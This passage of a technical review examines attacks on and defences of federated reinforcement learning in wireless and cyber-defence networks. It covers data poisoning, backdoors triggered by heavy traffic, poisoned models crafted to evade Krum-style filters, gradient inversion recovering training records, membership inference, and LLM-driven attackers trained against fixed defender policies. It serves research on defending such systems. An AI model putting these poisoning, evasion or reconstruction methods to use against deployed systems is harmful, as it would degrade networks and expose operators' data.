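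In the second attack, one station used the same share of false records to plant a backdoor that sent a station into deep sleep when its traffic was very heavy. Anyone could activate it by connecting a device with an enormous demand for data. Energy efficiency fell by 52 per cent at 70 Mbps. Ordinary busy traffic may have set off the backdoor at that load. If so, the backdoor would be more damaging than one with a rare trigger, but also easier to notice.

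Energy efficiency can understate the harm to users, because a sleeping station uses less power while failing to serve them. If all eight stations went from full power to deep sleep, the system's consumption would drop from 200 to 96 watts, and a 52 per cent loss of efficiency would mean that users received 77 per cent less data.

Two free riders among the eight stations did the least damage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that excluding malicious participants from the average matters more than retaining honest ones. That may hold when all the stations learn much the same thing. But in CyberForce, Krum lost nearly all its protection against several kinds of malware because it left out honest devices.

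### A filter that ignores direction

The proposed defence, refined-Krum, is designed to estimate how many participants are malicious. The server scores each model by its distance from the others, sorts the scores and finds the largest gap between consecutive scores. If that gap is much larger than the average gap, the server rejects the models with scores above the gap and averages the rest. Otherwise it adopts a single model. The large station takes over the sleep decisions of any station whose model it rejects. In the simulation, refined-Krum reversed almost all of the effect of the data poisoning and some of the effect of the backdoor, and it worked better than ordinary Krum against both.

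The printed formulas have a serious flaw. With θ_G as the previous shared policy and θ_n as the model of station *n*, they amount to

$$G_n=\lVert\theta_n-\theta_G\rVert,\qquad D_{nk}=\lvert G_n-G_k\rvert$$

*G* is the distance that a model has moved during local training. *D*, the supposed distance between two models, is only the difference between their *G* values. If an honest station moves its parameters by (3, 4) and an attacker moves them by (−3, −4), both have moved a distance of 5, so *D* is 0 although the two models are 10 apart.

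The attacker can even look like the most typical participant. Suppose four honest stations move 4.8, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.3 in the same direction, and an attacker moves 5.05 in the opposite direction. The attacker's differences in size from the others add up to 0.60, the lowest score. The honest stations score 1.25, 0.65, 0.65 and 1.25. The largest gap between scores, from 0.65 to 1.25, is almost four times the average gap, so refined-Krum would probably reject the two honest stations that scored 1.25 and keep the attacker.

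The filter may have worked in the simulation because false rewards caused larger corrections, which can be detected by length alone, or because the code measured distances properly. A later paper from the same group, *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), does not settle which, because it gives the same two formulas and also uses them in its Krum baseline. The original Krum measures the distance between the models themselves. If the code follows the formulas, neither paper tested the original Krum, and the poor results they report for Krum are little evidence of how well it works.

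### Attacks that imitate honest models

The 2025 simulation has 20 small stations with different traffic loads and 3 to 11 users each. When the researchers gave all stations identical conditions and plotted their models in two dimensions, the poisoned models were clearly separate from the honest ones. Under the more realistic, varied conditions, the honest models were so spread out that the poisoned ones were hard to identify.

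Both new attacks exploit this by staying close to honest models. The first uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces imitations and a discriminator tries to tell them from genuine examples.

1. The attacker takes part normally for a while and saves the output layer of each shared policy it receives.
2. It trains the generator to produce output layers that the discriminator cannot tell from the saved ones.
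3. It then feeds the generator a different kind of random noise, so that the result still resembles a real output layer but does not contain what the others have learned.
4. It puts this layer into the latest shared policy and submits the result.

The attacker needs only the shared policies and no training data, so it could join as a fake participant. It replaces about 100 of roughly 3,300 parameters, based on the layer sizes given.

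The second attack reverses the goal of learning. A malicious station trains its Q-network to minimise

$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\theta(s',a')+Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2+\omega\lVert\theta-\theta_G\rVert^2$$

Ordinary Q-learning has a minus sign before the last *Q* in the bracket. With a plus sign, the network learns the negative of each action's value. If only immediate rewards counted and two actions earned 5 and 2, it would learn −5 and −2 and prefer the worse action. The ω term penalises distance from the shared policy, which keeps the malicious model inconspicuous.

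With three malicious stations among 20, the losses were:

| Attack | Throughput | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified rewards in about 5 per cent of records | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Generated output layer | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Reversed learning | 69.3% | 79.5% |

The paper's abstract gives figures of 34 and 77 per cent for the two new attacks but does not specify what they measure. In both sets of figures, an attacker that wrote its own update did far more harm than one that only falsified records.

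### Defending at the server or at the station

Zhang and colleagues tried one defence at the server and another at the stations. The server picks a few models that are similar by the flawed distance measure and uses them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder should reconstruct models like these well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the server drops every model whose reconstruction error is above the average. Unless all the errors are equal, at least one is always above the average, so this rule removes honest stations even when nobody attacks.

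The stations defend themselves with knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Each station keeps its own policy, which decides its actions, and a copy of the shared policy. It runs both on its recent experience, turns their Q-values into probabilities and measures how far the two sets differ. If the difference is above a threshold Θ, the station trains its own policy only on its own experience and adjusts the copy towards that policy. If the difference is below Θ, it pulls its own policy towards the copy while it trains. In both cases it uploads the copy, and the server averages the copies.

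The autoencoder restored almost full performance against falsified rewards from five stations, and Krum and distillation restored at least 95 per cent. Krum barely helped against the generated layer and the autoencoder left performance well below normal, but distillation restored throughput to 95.3 per cent of normal and energy efficiency to 95.7 per cent. Against reversed learning, Krum reached at best 75 per cent of normal throughput and the autoencoder 81 per cent, while distillation restored nearly all of it, with energy efficiency at 94.2 per cent or more. Energy efficiency also recovered when the researchers turned on distillation 75 episodes after the attack began.

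The algorithm as printed also has a gap. A station that agrees with the shared policy returns its copy unchanged, so only the attackers move the average while all honest stations are below the threshold.

### How much the bound guarantees

Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the damage that any attack can do under distillation. To change the copy's choice in some state, an attacker must at least raise the second-best action to a tie with the best. If the station's own policy gives these actions probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the smallest difference that achieves this is

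$$E=p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2}+p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

The station rejects the shared policy if the average difference exceeds Θ. The researchers conclude that the attacker can change the choice in at most a fraction Θ/*Ē* of states, where *Ē* is the average of *E*.

Their printed formula for *E*, the cost of an attack, uses the exponentials of the Q-values instead of the probabilities, which makes *E* too high. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the correct value is about 0.10, but the printed formula gives 1.12. With a threshold of 0.05, the printed bound would be about 4 per cent of states and the corrected one about 50 per cent. Adding 1 to all three Q-values changes neither the probabilities nor the policy, so *E* should stay the same, but the printed formula multiplies it by 2.7.

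The average is also the wrong divisor, because an attacker with a limited budget would start with the states that are easiest to change, where the two best actions are nearly tied. Each such change does the station little harm in that state, but the attacker can make more of them than the supposed maximum.

Other assumptions matter more for security. A station compares the two policies only on its own recent experience. If a backdoor responds to a signal missing from that experience, the comparison shows no difference, and the station may learn the backdoor from the copy. The proof also assumes that local data are always enough to train the station's own policy to choose the best action, but such a station has little reason to join a federation. A station that has never seen a new attack needs a policy different from its own, yet a useful shared policy that differs enough would fail the test,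 as a poisoned one would.

### Would the participants have done better alone?

Distillation falls back on independent learning when the shared policy looks wrong, so the 95 per cent it restored may be roughly what the stations would have achieved by training alone from the start. The 2025 study has no independent-learning baseline, so its results cannot show whether the federation still helped under attack. In the 2023 study, independent learning earned much lower rewards than the honest federation, but the only evidence reported is a training curve at 40 Mbps without an attack.

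After an 18 per cent loss, the federation is still ahead of independent learning only if it was more than 22 per cent more efficient before the attack. To stay ahead after the 52 per cent loss from the backdoor, it must have been more than twice as efficient, and after the 79.5 per cent loss from reversed learning, almost five times. Gains that large seem unlikely, and the simulated driving and Half Cheetah results described earlier show that an attacked federation can do worse than independent learning. If the stations learned independently, a compromised station's bad decisions would also affect mostly its own users.

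### Attacks on slicing agents outside a federation

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, attack a single base station that learns which of three slices to serve. The slices are for broadband, low-latency traffic, and small connected devices, and they need five, three and one blocks of spectrum respectively. The attacker is an outsider whose jammer can disrupt five blocks at a time. It cannot see the internal state of the base station's agent, but it can detect the short messages that users' devices send to report failed transmissions. It trains its own agent to cause as many of these failures as possible.

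The jammer learned not to attack the broadband slice, since doing so would have used up the whole budget, and to jam the other two slices together. Those two slices then persistently failed to meet their service guarantees. The agent's reward returned to normal after the jamming stopped. The experiment shows how an outsider can lower an agent's reward through radio interference alone.

Tashman and Cherkaoui's experiment is weaker evidence that false rewards corrupt a policy. The base station has 11 blocks and the three slices need nine in total, so the best policy is to serve every slice that requests blocks. Jamming causes failures even if the agent makes no mistakes, and the reported violations do not separate failures caused by jamming from those caused by the agent. The experiment also does not test whether a jammed station would pass a corrupted policy on to a federation.

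Tashman and Cherkaoui also describe earlier attacks on learning applications in Open RAN, a design for radio networks that lets operators install control software from different suppliers. Lacava and colleagues tested data poisoning and backdoors against such applications and found that these attacks could manipulate control decisions and severely degrade the network. In another study, a malicious cell in a network shared by several operators falsified its performance reports to gain an unfair share of spectrum. Tashman and Cherkaoui mention no federation in either case, but the second is still relevant to federated systems because it shows what a rival operator could gain. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) proposes a method for detecting and cleaning backdoored Open RAN applications.

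*Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* (2023) protects an agent that admits or rejects slice requests, again without a federation. It trains several policies with different settings and picks one at random, so an attacker who manipulates states and rewards cannot be sure which policy is in use. The paper reports that this made the agent more robust. Ordinary federation removes this variety because every member runs the same policy, so an input that fools one member will usually fool the others.

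### How far simulators support claims about real defence

The sleep-control results come entirely from simulation, as does nearly all evidence on learned defenders that act on a whole network. The main benchmark for teams of such defenders is CAGE Challenge 4, a successor to the competition described earlier. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its five agents, which each guard part of a network and can send one another a single byte per step. Simulated users do their work and occasionally let the attacker in through phishing. The agents are one team, not a federation of separate organisations, and they share a reward that falls when users lose service.

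Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited this benchmark with its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. They found that scores can change a great deal when nothing changes on the network. Restoring a machine takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any order given to an agent that is still busy. It still deducts one point for each discarded restore order, a penalty that the official reward tables do not list. When the auditors switched off the check that keeps H-MARL from giving such orders, it lost 146 points per episode, more than its entire normal loss of about 131, even though the simulator carried out the same actions as before. The restore penalty also accounts for 40 of the 51 points that separate the two defenders.

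A federation that judged members by reward on this benchmark could therefore mistake wasted orders for sabotage. Scores also vary by chance. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points on the same 100 episodes, while the first and second entries on the leaderboard are less than five points apart. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training code, the average scores ranged from −317 to −190. Researchers who compared one clean training run with one poisoned run could mistake a difference of that size for the effect of the attack.

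Zhang and colleagues' 2025 study repeats its simulations ten times, which makes its results less vulnerable to chance. A loss of 69 or 79 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3.9 per cent loss of energy efficiency from falsified rewards is less certain, as are the differences between rules in CyberForce's tables.

Results also depend on the simulated attacker. When Rice and colleagues made the CAGE 4 attacker move faster and concentrate on disrupting services, both defenders lost about six times as much. A score against one scripted attacker therefore poorly predicts performance against another. The audit covers only CAGE 4 and does not show that the sleep-control simulators have similar faults. Its authors know of no defender in production that uses reinforcement learning to choose its responses, so the simulated losses cannot be checked against records from live networks. Simulations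 can show that an attack is possible and why it works, but the percentages apply only to the conditions tested.

| Study | Participants | Malicious share | Largest reported effect | Baseline for that effect | Independent learning under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Federations of 10 and 20 devices | 10 to 90% | Plain averaging falls to about 50% accuracy with one noisy device | Unattacked federation, above 98% | Not measured |
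| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Federation of 8 small base stations | 12.5% (free riders 25%) | Energy efficiency down 52% | Unattacked federation | Not measured, only compared without an attack |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Federation of 20 small base stations | 15% (25% in one defence test) | Energy efficiency down 79.5% | Unattacked federation | Not measured |
| Tashman and Cherkaoui | One base station, no federation | None, an outside jammer | Two of three slices persistently break their guarantees | Same agent without jamming | Does not apply |

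## What can others learn from a shared policy or gradient?

A network defender trains on records that contain much of what an organisation would want to keep secret. Each record consists of an observation *s*, the action *a* that the agent took, the reward *r* and the next observation *s′*. The observations describe traffic, alerts and machines, so enough of them would reveal the network's layout and the attacks it has suffered. The actions and rewards show how the site responds and whether its responses work. A network-slicing agent's records show how many customers an operator has and how well it serves them. The server receives updates computed from these records, and every member receives the resulting policy.

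### Recovering a record from its gradient

Suppose a defender observes three numbers: failed logins, new outgoing connections and ransomware alerts. A single linear layer estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, the bias. The agent trains on one record, in which it observed (3, 1, 0). The layer puts the value *Q* of the chosen action at 2, but the target *y* is 2.5, so the error is −0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients for the weights *w* and the bias *b* are

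$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=(Q-y)\,s=(-1.5,\,-0.5,\,0),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=Q-y=-0.5$$

The server divides the first by the second and gets (3, 1, 0), the exact observation. It also learns which action the agent took, because each action has its own weights and only the chosen action's weights have a nonzero gradient.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues explain in *FedDef* (2022) that the same division works on the first layer of a deeper network. Each hidden unit's weight gradient is its bias gradient times the input, so one unit with a nonzero bias gradient is enough to recover the input.

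The reward and the next observation are harder to recover. The server has the network, so it can compute *Q* = 2 for the recovered observation and work out that the target was 2.5. But the target is a sum, *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.7 followed by a state with value 2 gives 2.5, and so does a reward of −2 followed by a state with value 5. Both cases produce the same gradient. Many different observations can also have the same value, so even a known value would not identify *s′*.

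Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient generally fails to recover a record when the gradients are averaged over several records. Suppose the agent also trains on a second record with the same action, the observation (0, 2, 4) and an error of 1. The weight gradients add up to (−1.5, 1.5, 4) and the bias gradients to 0.5. Dividing gives (−3, 3, 8), which matches neither record and includes a negative number of failed logins. In a deep network, one record can still leak from a batch if some hidden unit responds only to that record, because the other records then add nothing to the unit's gradient.

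### Filling the gaps with prior knowledge

He and Anle (2025), in *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attack the ambiguity directly. Their attacker starts with a random guess at the whole record, computes the gradient that this guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until the gradient matches the real one. The Regularization Gradient Inversion Attack (RGIA) also penalises implausible guesses. It minimises

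$$\lVert g(\tilde s,\tilde a,\tilde r,\tilde s')-g\rVert^2+c_1\lVert\tilde s-\mu\rVert^2+c_2\,\rho(\tilde r)^2+c_3\lVert f(\tilde s,\tilde a)-\tilde s'\rVert^2$$

where *g* is the real gradient and the tildes mark guesses. The second term keeps the observation near μ, the average of some observations the attacker already has. In the third, ρ is the amount by which the guessed reward falls outside the possible range. The last uses *f*, a model of the environment's dynamics that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action.

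In the example above, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the next state must be worth between 1.7 and 3.9. This rules out the reward of −2. If the dynamics model then predicts a next state worth 2, the reward must have been 0.7.

He and Anle tested federations of three agents that sent the gradients of their value networks to a server. The tasks were Atari games, a car race, four simulated walking or hopping robots, and Frozen Lake, a small grid puzzle. For one record from the Hopper robot, the attack took 17 seconds and recovered the observation with a mean squared error of about 0.0000012, or roughly 0.001 per feature. It recovered the right action 93 per cent of the time in the game Pong and 89 per cent in Qbert. Four attacks from supervised learning generally did worse. In the game Seaquest, one of them produced a picture without the divers in the original. All the attacks did very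 well on Frozen Lake.

The gradient alone reveals most of the observation, as the hand calculation suggests. For the Walker2d robot, a dynamics model trained on 3,000 records reduced the already tiny observation error by only about a quarter, although it raised the share of correct actions from 77 to 88 per cent. In Pong, the recovered images scored 0.93 for similarity to the originals without the observation prior and 0.96 with it, where 1 means identical. A server that knows little about a site could therefore recover much of what the site observed.

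The priors also made repeated attacks on the same gradient produce more similar reconstructions, but the size of the effect depended on the task. The average distance between reconstructions from different starting guesses fell by 62 per cent in the game Breakout and by 19 per cent for the Ant robot. He and Anle describe the reduction as more than 60 per cent, which their figures support only for Breakout.

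They also claim to prove that the best guess always has a reward within the permitted range, but a penalty cannot guarantee this. For example, if the gradient term is (*r* − 2)² and the penalty for exceeding a limit of 1 is (*r* − 1)², their sum is smallest at *r* = 1.5, which is above the limit. The main theorem shows only that the best guess fits the gradient and the priors reasonably well, and a false record can also fit them.

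### From one record to a real update

The attack became much less accurate as the number of records behind each gradient grew:

| Records in the gradient | Mean squared error, Hopper | Mean squared error, Pong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000012 | 0.000008 |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 0.00027 |
| 5 | 0.000076 | 0.0010 |
| 8 | 0.00012 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 0.044 |

In Pong, where each observation is an image, reconstruction often failed when a gradient covered more than three records. Hopper's observations are short lists of numbers, as a network defender's usually are, and errors stayed small even with ten records. But ten is a tiny batch for FRL. In the Cart Pole federations of Fang and colleagues, each gradient covers 16 episodes of up to 500 steps, so up to 8,000 records. Those participants also send policy gradients, whereas He and Anle attacked value-network gradients.

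RGIA needs prior data and each participant's separate gradient, which the server has in plain FRL. He and Anle limit the prior data to 0.3 per cent of a training set of one million records, but that is still about 3,000 records from the same environment as the victim's. In a federation of network defenders, a curious server might get similar records from another member or from an intruder who has watched the site. If the sites differ, such records could make the attack less accurate. With only 500 records in Pong and Qbert, the estimated average observation was so inaccurate that the attack did worse with it than with no observation prior.

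The dynamics model is probably the least realistic requirement for network defence. A simulated robot obeys fixed physics, so its next position follows closely from its current one and the forces it applies. A defender's next observation also depends on what the users and the intruder do, so even a well-trained model would often predict it wrongly.

He and Anle tried several protections, which had drawbacks. Noise with a variance of 0.01 cut the share of correctly recovered actions in Hopper to 10 per cent, but the agent's reward also fell to 35, from 95.5 at the lowest noise level. The paper's main text and appendix contain conflicting accounts of whether encryption stopped the attack.

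Many participants send parameters instead of gradients. After a single local step, the server can still recover the gradient by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones and dividing by the negative of the learning rate. After many steps, it can recover only the sum of the gradients, each calculated from slightly different parameters. In Abouaomar and colleagues' slicing system, one operator's records from a round contain about 650,000 numbers, more than the roughly 500,000 parameters of its four networks. The server therefore could not recover every record exactly without a lot of prior information about them. He and Anle did not test their attack on updates from many steps.

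A long round can still reveal which attacks a site has suffered. In the example, the ransomware alert was 0, so the gradient for its weight was also 0. With ordinary gradient descent, that weight stays the same until the alert occurs, even over thousands of steps. If it has changed when the server receives the parameters, the site has trained on at least one ransomware alert. This test works only if the site encodes the absence of an alert as 0. If the site rescales its features and that 0 becomes another number, the weight changes even without an alert.

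Other participants usually see only averages, but each can subtract its own contribution, as AdAMInG attackers do. In a federation of two, this reveals the other participant's exact update. Krum can expose an individual update in a federation of any size, because the server selects one participant's model and sends it to everyone without averaging.

### Traffic recovered from a federated detector

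Chen and colleagues studied reconstruction on real network data, in federations that train supervised intrusion detectors. The records can include addresses, ports, protocols, arrival times, packet sizes and data rates. The team used the division shown above and the guess-and-adjust method without RGIA's priors for rewards and dynamics. On four datasets, the existing defences they tested gave little protection.

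They also tested what an attacker could do with the recovered records. One method trains a generator on recovered harmless traffic to produce malicious traffic that resembles it. Another makes small changes to recovered malicious traffic until a detector accepts it. Even with existing defences in place, some of the resulting traffic evaded Kitsune, an established intrusion detector, so leaked training data can help an attacker break into a network as well as spy on it.

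A detector's record contains traffic labelled harmless or malicious. A defence agent's record also contains the site's response and its outcome, so reconstructing it would reveal more about the site. But the evidence that such records can be reconstructed is indirect. Chen and colleagues reconstructed traffic without actions or rewards, and He and Anle reconstructed actions and rewards from games and simulated robots.

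### What a finished policy reveals

Someone who never sees an update can still learn about the environment from the policy. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, tested an attacker who can ask a trained policy what it would do in any state. This attacker knows the possible states and actions and the reward function, but not the policy's parameters. The secret was a floor plan of 7 by 7 cells, in which the agent had learned to reach a goal while sensing the distance to obstacles in eight directions. The attack works as follows:

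1. The attacker generates random floor plans that obey simple rules, such as walls one cell thick.
2. It trains a policy for each plan and counts the states in which that policy agrees with the target policy.
3. It keeps the plans with the most agreement, combines pairs of them, changes a few cells at random and repeats the process.

Over 20 floor plans, the attack recovered 90 per cent of cells from DQN policies (about five wrong cells per plan) and 96 per cent from policy-gradient policies (about two). Random guessing for a similar time recovered 61 and 69 per cent respectively. The policy-gradient agents leaked more because they gave the attacker a probability for every action, while the DQN agents gave only their first choice. A member of a federation has the parameters, so it can calculate all of these values itself.

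In a second experiment, the attacker had to identify which of several possible environments the agent had trained in. It trained its own policies in each environment, recorded how well each policy did in all the others, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns in these scores. It then ran the target policy through the same tests. It correctly identified which of five road surfaces had been used in a driving simulator 94 per cent of the time, and which of six robot configurations 81 to 82 per cent of the time. An attacker with a shortlist of likely network layouts could try the same method, although simulating each layout would be much harder.

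Pan and colleagues attribute the leak to overfitting. When they removed the obstacles from one map, the agent still followed its old route around where they had been. They suggest that a policy that works well in many environments reveals less about each one. This is a point in favour of federation, because a policy trained across many sites does not exactly describe any one of them.

A member can sometimes undo this mixing by using what it knows about its own site. In the earlier example, where isolating a machine worked 90 per cent of the time at one site and 10 per cent at another, the shared values reflected the average of 50 per cent. If the first site can infer that average, it can work out that the other site's rate was 10 per cent. In a federation of ten sites, it could infer only the average of the other nine.

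Vietri, Balle and colleagues (2020), in *Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees*, also consider users who probe an agent to learn about earlier users. A subscriber could do this to a slicing agent by varying its demands and watching how much bandwidth it gets. Vietri and colleagues also show that successive releases can reveal more than a single one. Suppose each user has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a system publishes the running total, always adding the same random number to hide it. The published total is 2.3 after the fourth user and 4.3 after the sixth. If the fourth and sixth users share what they know, they can subtract one total from the other, which cancels the random number and leaves 2. The sixth user contributed 1, so the fifth must also have contributed 1.

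Members of a federation receive a new policy every round and can compare it with the previous one. If the policy suddenly responds differently to one kind of traffic, some member has probably just encountered a new attack.

### Was this record in the training data?

A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a model was trained on a particular record. In network defence, the most interesting record to test may be held by an intruder, who knows exactly what they did at a site. If they could tell that the shared policy had been trained on a record of that activity, they would know that a member had recorded the intrusion.

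Pan and colleagues considered this question inapplicable to reinforcement learning, because the agent gathers its data as it learns. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) examines an agent that learns from a fixed batch of past experience, where the question does apply. The attacker sees only the finished policy's behaviour. It trains a substitute agent on its own data and pairs the substitute's behaviour with trajectories (sequences of records from whole episodes), some of which were in the substitute's training data. A classifier learns to tell which pairs contain training trajectories, and the attacker then applies it to the real policy.

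On three simulated robot tasks, the attack was more than 84 per cent accurate for single trajectories and more than 97 per cent for collections of them. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time if half the candidates were in the training data. Accuracy fell when the researchers broke up the order of events within the trajectories used to train the classifier. It was higher for agents that had earned more reward during training, so a better policy may reveal more about its training data.

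These results may overstate the danger to a federation. The attacker could train its substitute in the same environment as the target agent, which a rival operator usually can't do. The target agent had also learned from a single batch, whereas a shared policy combines the experience of many sites. Even a successful attack on the shared policy would show only that some member had the record, not which one.

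Sites with unusual traffic are probably the most exposed. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) notes that differences between participants' data make membership inference easier. Robust aggregation rules are also more likely to reject updates from a site with unusual traffic, so it may reveal more than other members and contribute less to the shared policy.

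### A defence that every member can practise against

A malicious member can learn how to attack its partners' networks without poisoning the policy. If it trains honestly, the server has no reason to reject its updates, and in every round it receives the policy that protects the others. It can test attacks against that policy on its own computers without setting off an alarm, whereas an outsider testing them on a live network would risk discovery each time. An attack that succeeds in these tests may then work at every site that uses the policy. A member that leaves the federation can keep its copy, which stays useful until the others' policy has changed substantially.

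*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what such practice can achieve. It trains a separate attacker against each of four learned defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. One language model proposes a strategy, a second turns it into a program, and the simulator runs the program against the defender, whose policy stays fixed. The results serve as rewards for training the first model. The reported settings amount to about 2,400 attempts per defender.

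The trained attackers increased the defenders' losses by 628 per cent on average compared with the benchmark's scripted attacker, with a range of 138 to 930 per cent. The same language model without this training increased losses by 183 per cent, and a conventional reinforcement learning attacker increased them by 36 per cent. In a second simulator, CyberWheel, the conventional attacker did slightly more damage than the language model, and both eliminated nearly all of the defender's reward.

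It is unclear how much of this damage came from weaknesses specific to each policy. For their audit of the benchmark, Rice and colleagues wrote the more aggressive attacker by hand in Trident's strategy format, without a language model or any training. The H-MARL Expert defender lost 843 points against it and 850 against Trident's trained attacker, so a generally stronger opponent could explain nearly all the damage to this defender. The KEEP defender lost 1,116 points to the handwritten attacker, while a version that Masukawa and colleagues had retrained lost 2,084 to theirs. The attacker's training may have mattered more here, but the two figures come from different copies of the defender.

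Masukawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on instructions and log-reading tools written by hand for each simulator. A member would have to adapt them to its partners' networks, which it may know only roughly. Other researchers are developing similar attackers. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), a language model sets the strategy every 20 steps in CAGE 4, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning chooses each action.

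How much a member can practise attacks on its partners depends on how much of the policy the federation shares. Under FedAvg, the member has the complete defence policy that its partners use. In Peivand and Nosratabadi's microgrid design, it has only the shared encoder and its own output layers, so it can see how its partners encode their observations but cannot reproduce their decisions.

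## Can a federation hide its members' updates and still catch a poisoned one?

A federation can prevent its members' updates from revealing their records by adding random noise to the updates, or by encrypting them so that the server can decrypt only their sum. Both methods make a malicious update harder to recognise, because most robust aggregation rules compare individual updates. However, privacy also requires a limit on how much any one member can change the shared policy, and that limit applies to attackers too.

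### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) compares two runs of the same training procedure, one with a certain piece of data and one without it. The procedure includes random noise, so each run could end in many different policies. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025), in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, use the standard definition. If datasets *D* and *D′* differ in one piece of data, the procedure *M* must satisfy, for every set *E* of possible results,

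$$P(M(D)\in E)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in E)+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the federation trained on a record of their attack. If δ is negligible, studying the policy can raise that probability to at most 73 per cent when ε is 1 and 99.3 per cent when ε is 5.

The promise depends on what counts as one piece of data:

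| Protected unit | What it hides in a defended network |
|---|---|
| Transition | A single observation, action and reward |
| Episode | One intrusion from beginning to end |
| Participant | Everything a site has recorded |

When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes *k*ε for *k* units. An ε of 0.1 per transition is therefore an ε of 3 for a 30-step episode and 48 for a site that contributes 16 such episodes. A network's layout influences nearly every record, so only protecting the whole participant reliably hides the layout.

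Rio and colleagues protect episodes, with each user contributing one. They also argue for protecting the released policy itself, whereas much earlier work protects only the actions recommended to other users. Protecting the policy suits a federation, because every member receives it and can examine it.

### Clipping, noise and the number of participants

A gradient can be arbitrarily long, so no fixed amount of noise could hide every possible one. DP training therefore clips each update *g* to a maximum length *C*:

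$$\bar g=\frac{g}{\max(1,\lVert g\rVert/C)}$$

The update (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping with *C* = 1 scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The server then adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *zC* to every parameter of the sum, and divides by the number of participants. The noise multiplier *z* sets the strength of the protection. For one release with δ = 0.00001, the formula that Rio and colleagues recommend gives an ε of about 5 when *z* = 1 and about 1.6 when *z* = 3.

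For a policy with 10,000 parameters and *z* = 1, the noise on the sum has a typical length of √10,000 × *C* = 100*C*. Averaging over 30 participants reduces this to about 3.3*C*, while the average update can be no longer than *C*.

This arrangement requires a server that participants trust with their clean updates. Under local differential privacy, each participant adds noise before sending anything. Thirty independent noise vectors, each of length 100*C*, sum to a vector of length about 548*C*, and dividing by 30 leaves noise of length about 18*C* in the average.

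| | 30 participants | 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the clipped updates | At most *C* | At most *C* |
| Noise added once to the sum | 3.3*C* | 0.01*C* |
| Noise added by every participant | 18*C* | *C* |

The table uses the same *z* throughout. A participant that wants to hide which of two updates it sent, not just whether it took part, may need twice the noise, because two clipped updates can be 2*C* apart.

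Participant-level privacy thus adds little noise to the average in a federation of many thousands of devices, but much more in one with a few operators. The slicing system of Abouaomar and colleagues has three operators and a policy of about 126,000 parameters. With *z* = 1, the noise in the average would have a length of about 118*C* if it were added once, and about 205*C* if each operator added its own. Sharing only part of the policy would reduce the noise, but halving it requires cutting the number of shared parameters to a quarter.

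Noise longer than the signal does not necessarily prevent learning, because it is spread over thousands of directions. With 30 participants and noise added once, its typical size along the direction of the signal is only *C*/30. Noise from different rounds also partly cancels, while a steady signal accumulates. The danger is that large random steps in all the other directions damage the policy. In their analysis of a single noisy step, Rio and colleagues find that to keep it within a safe distance of the old policy, the clipping length must shrink in proportion to

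$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+z^2d}}$$

where *d* is the number of parameters. For one user's update with *z* = 1 and 10,000 parameters, this means clipping about 100 times more tightly than without noise, or using a learning rate that much lower. Training then takes smaller steps and needs more of them.

### One release or a hundred

A federation releases a new policy every round, and each release reveals a little more about a participant who contributes to all of them. With Gaussian noise, 100 releases with *z* = 1 reveal as much as one release with *z* = 0.1, for which the formula above gives an ε of about 95. Keeping the total ε at 5 would require *z* = 10 in every round. In the 30-member example, the noise would then have a length of 33*C* if it were added once, or 183*C* if every participant added it.

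Rio and colleagues avoid this accumulation because their algorithm uses each user's data for only one update and discards it. A federation can do the same if it protects episodes instead of participants. Suppose each of the 30 members clips the gradients of 16 new episodes to length *C* in every round. The server then averages 480 clipped gradients, and noise added once has a length of only 0.2*C*.

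The saving depends on using each episode only once. Deep Q-learning agents, including the base stations and sensor defenders described earlier, reuse old experience, and Rio and colleagues note that the privacy guarantee for such methods needs more careful accounting. They add noise only to the policy's updates, because their attacker never sees the critic. A federation that shares its critics must protect those as well. An optimiser that stores past gradients can also carry one user's data into the next update without noise, so Rio and colleagues replace the stored gradients with the noisy gradient at the start of each round.

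### What the noise costs in practice

Rio and colleagues tested their method with updates from eight users at a time. They had one central trainer and no separate organisations, but the calculation is the same as in a federation with a trusted server. The table gives final rewards for an ordinary PPO agent and for two levels of noise:

| Task | No noise | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
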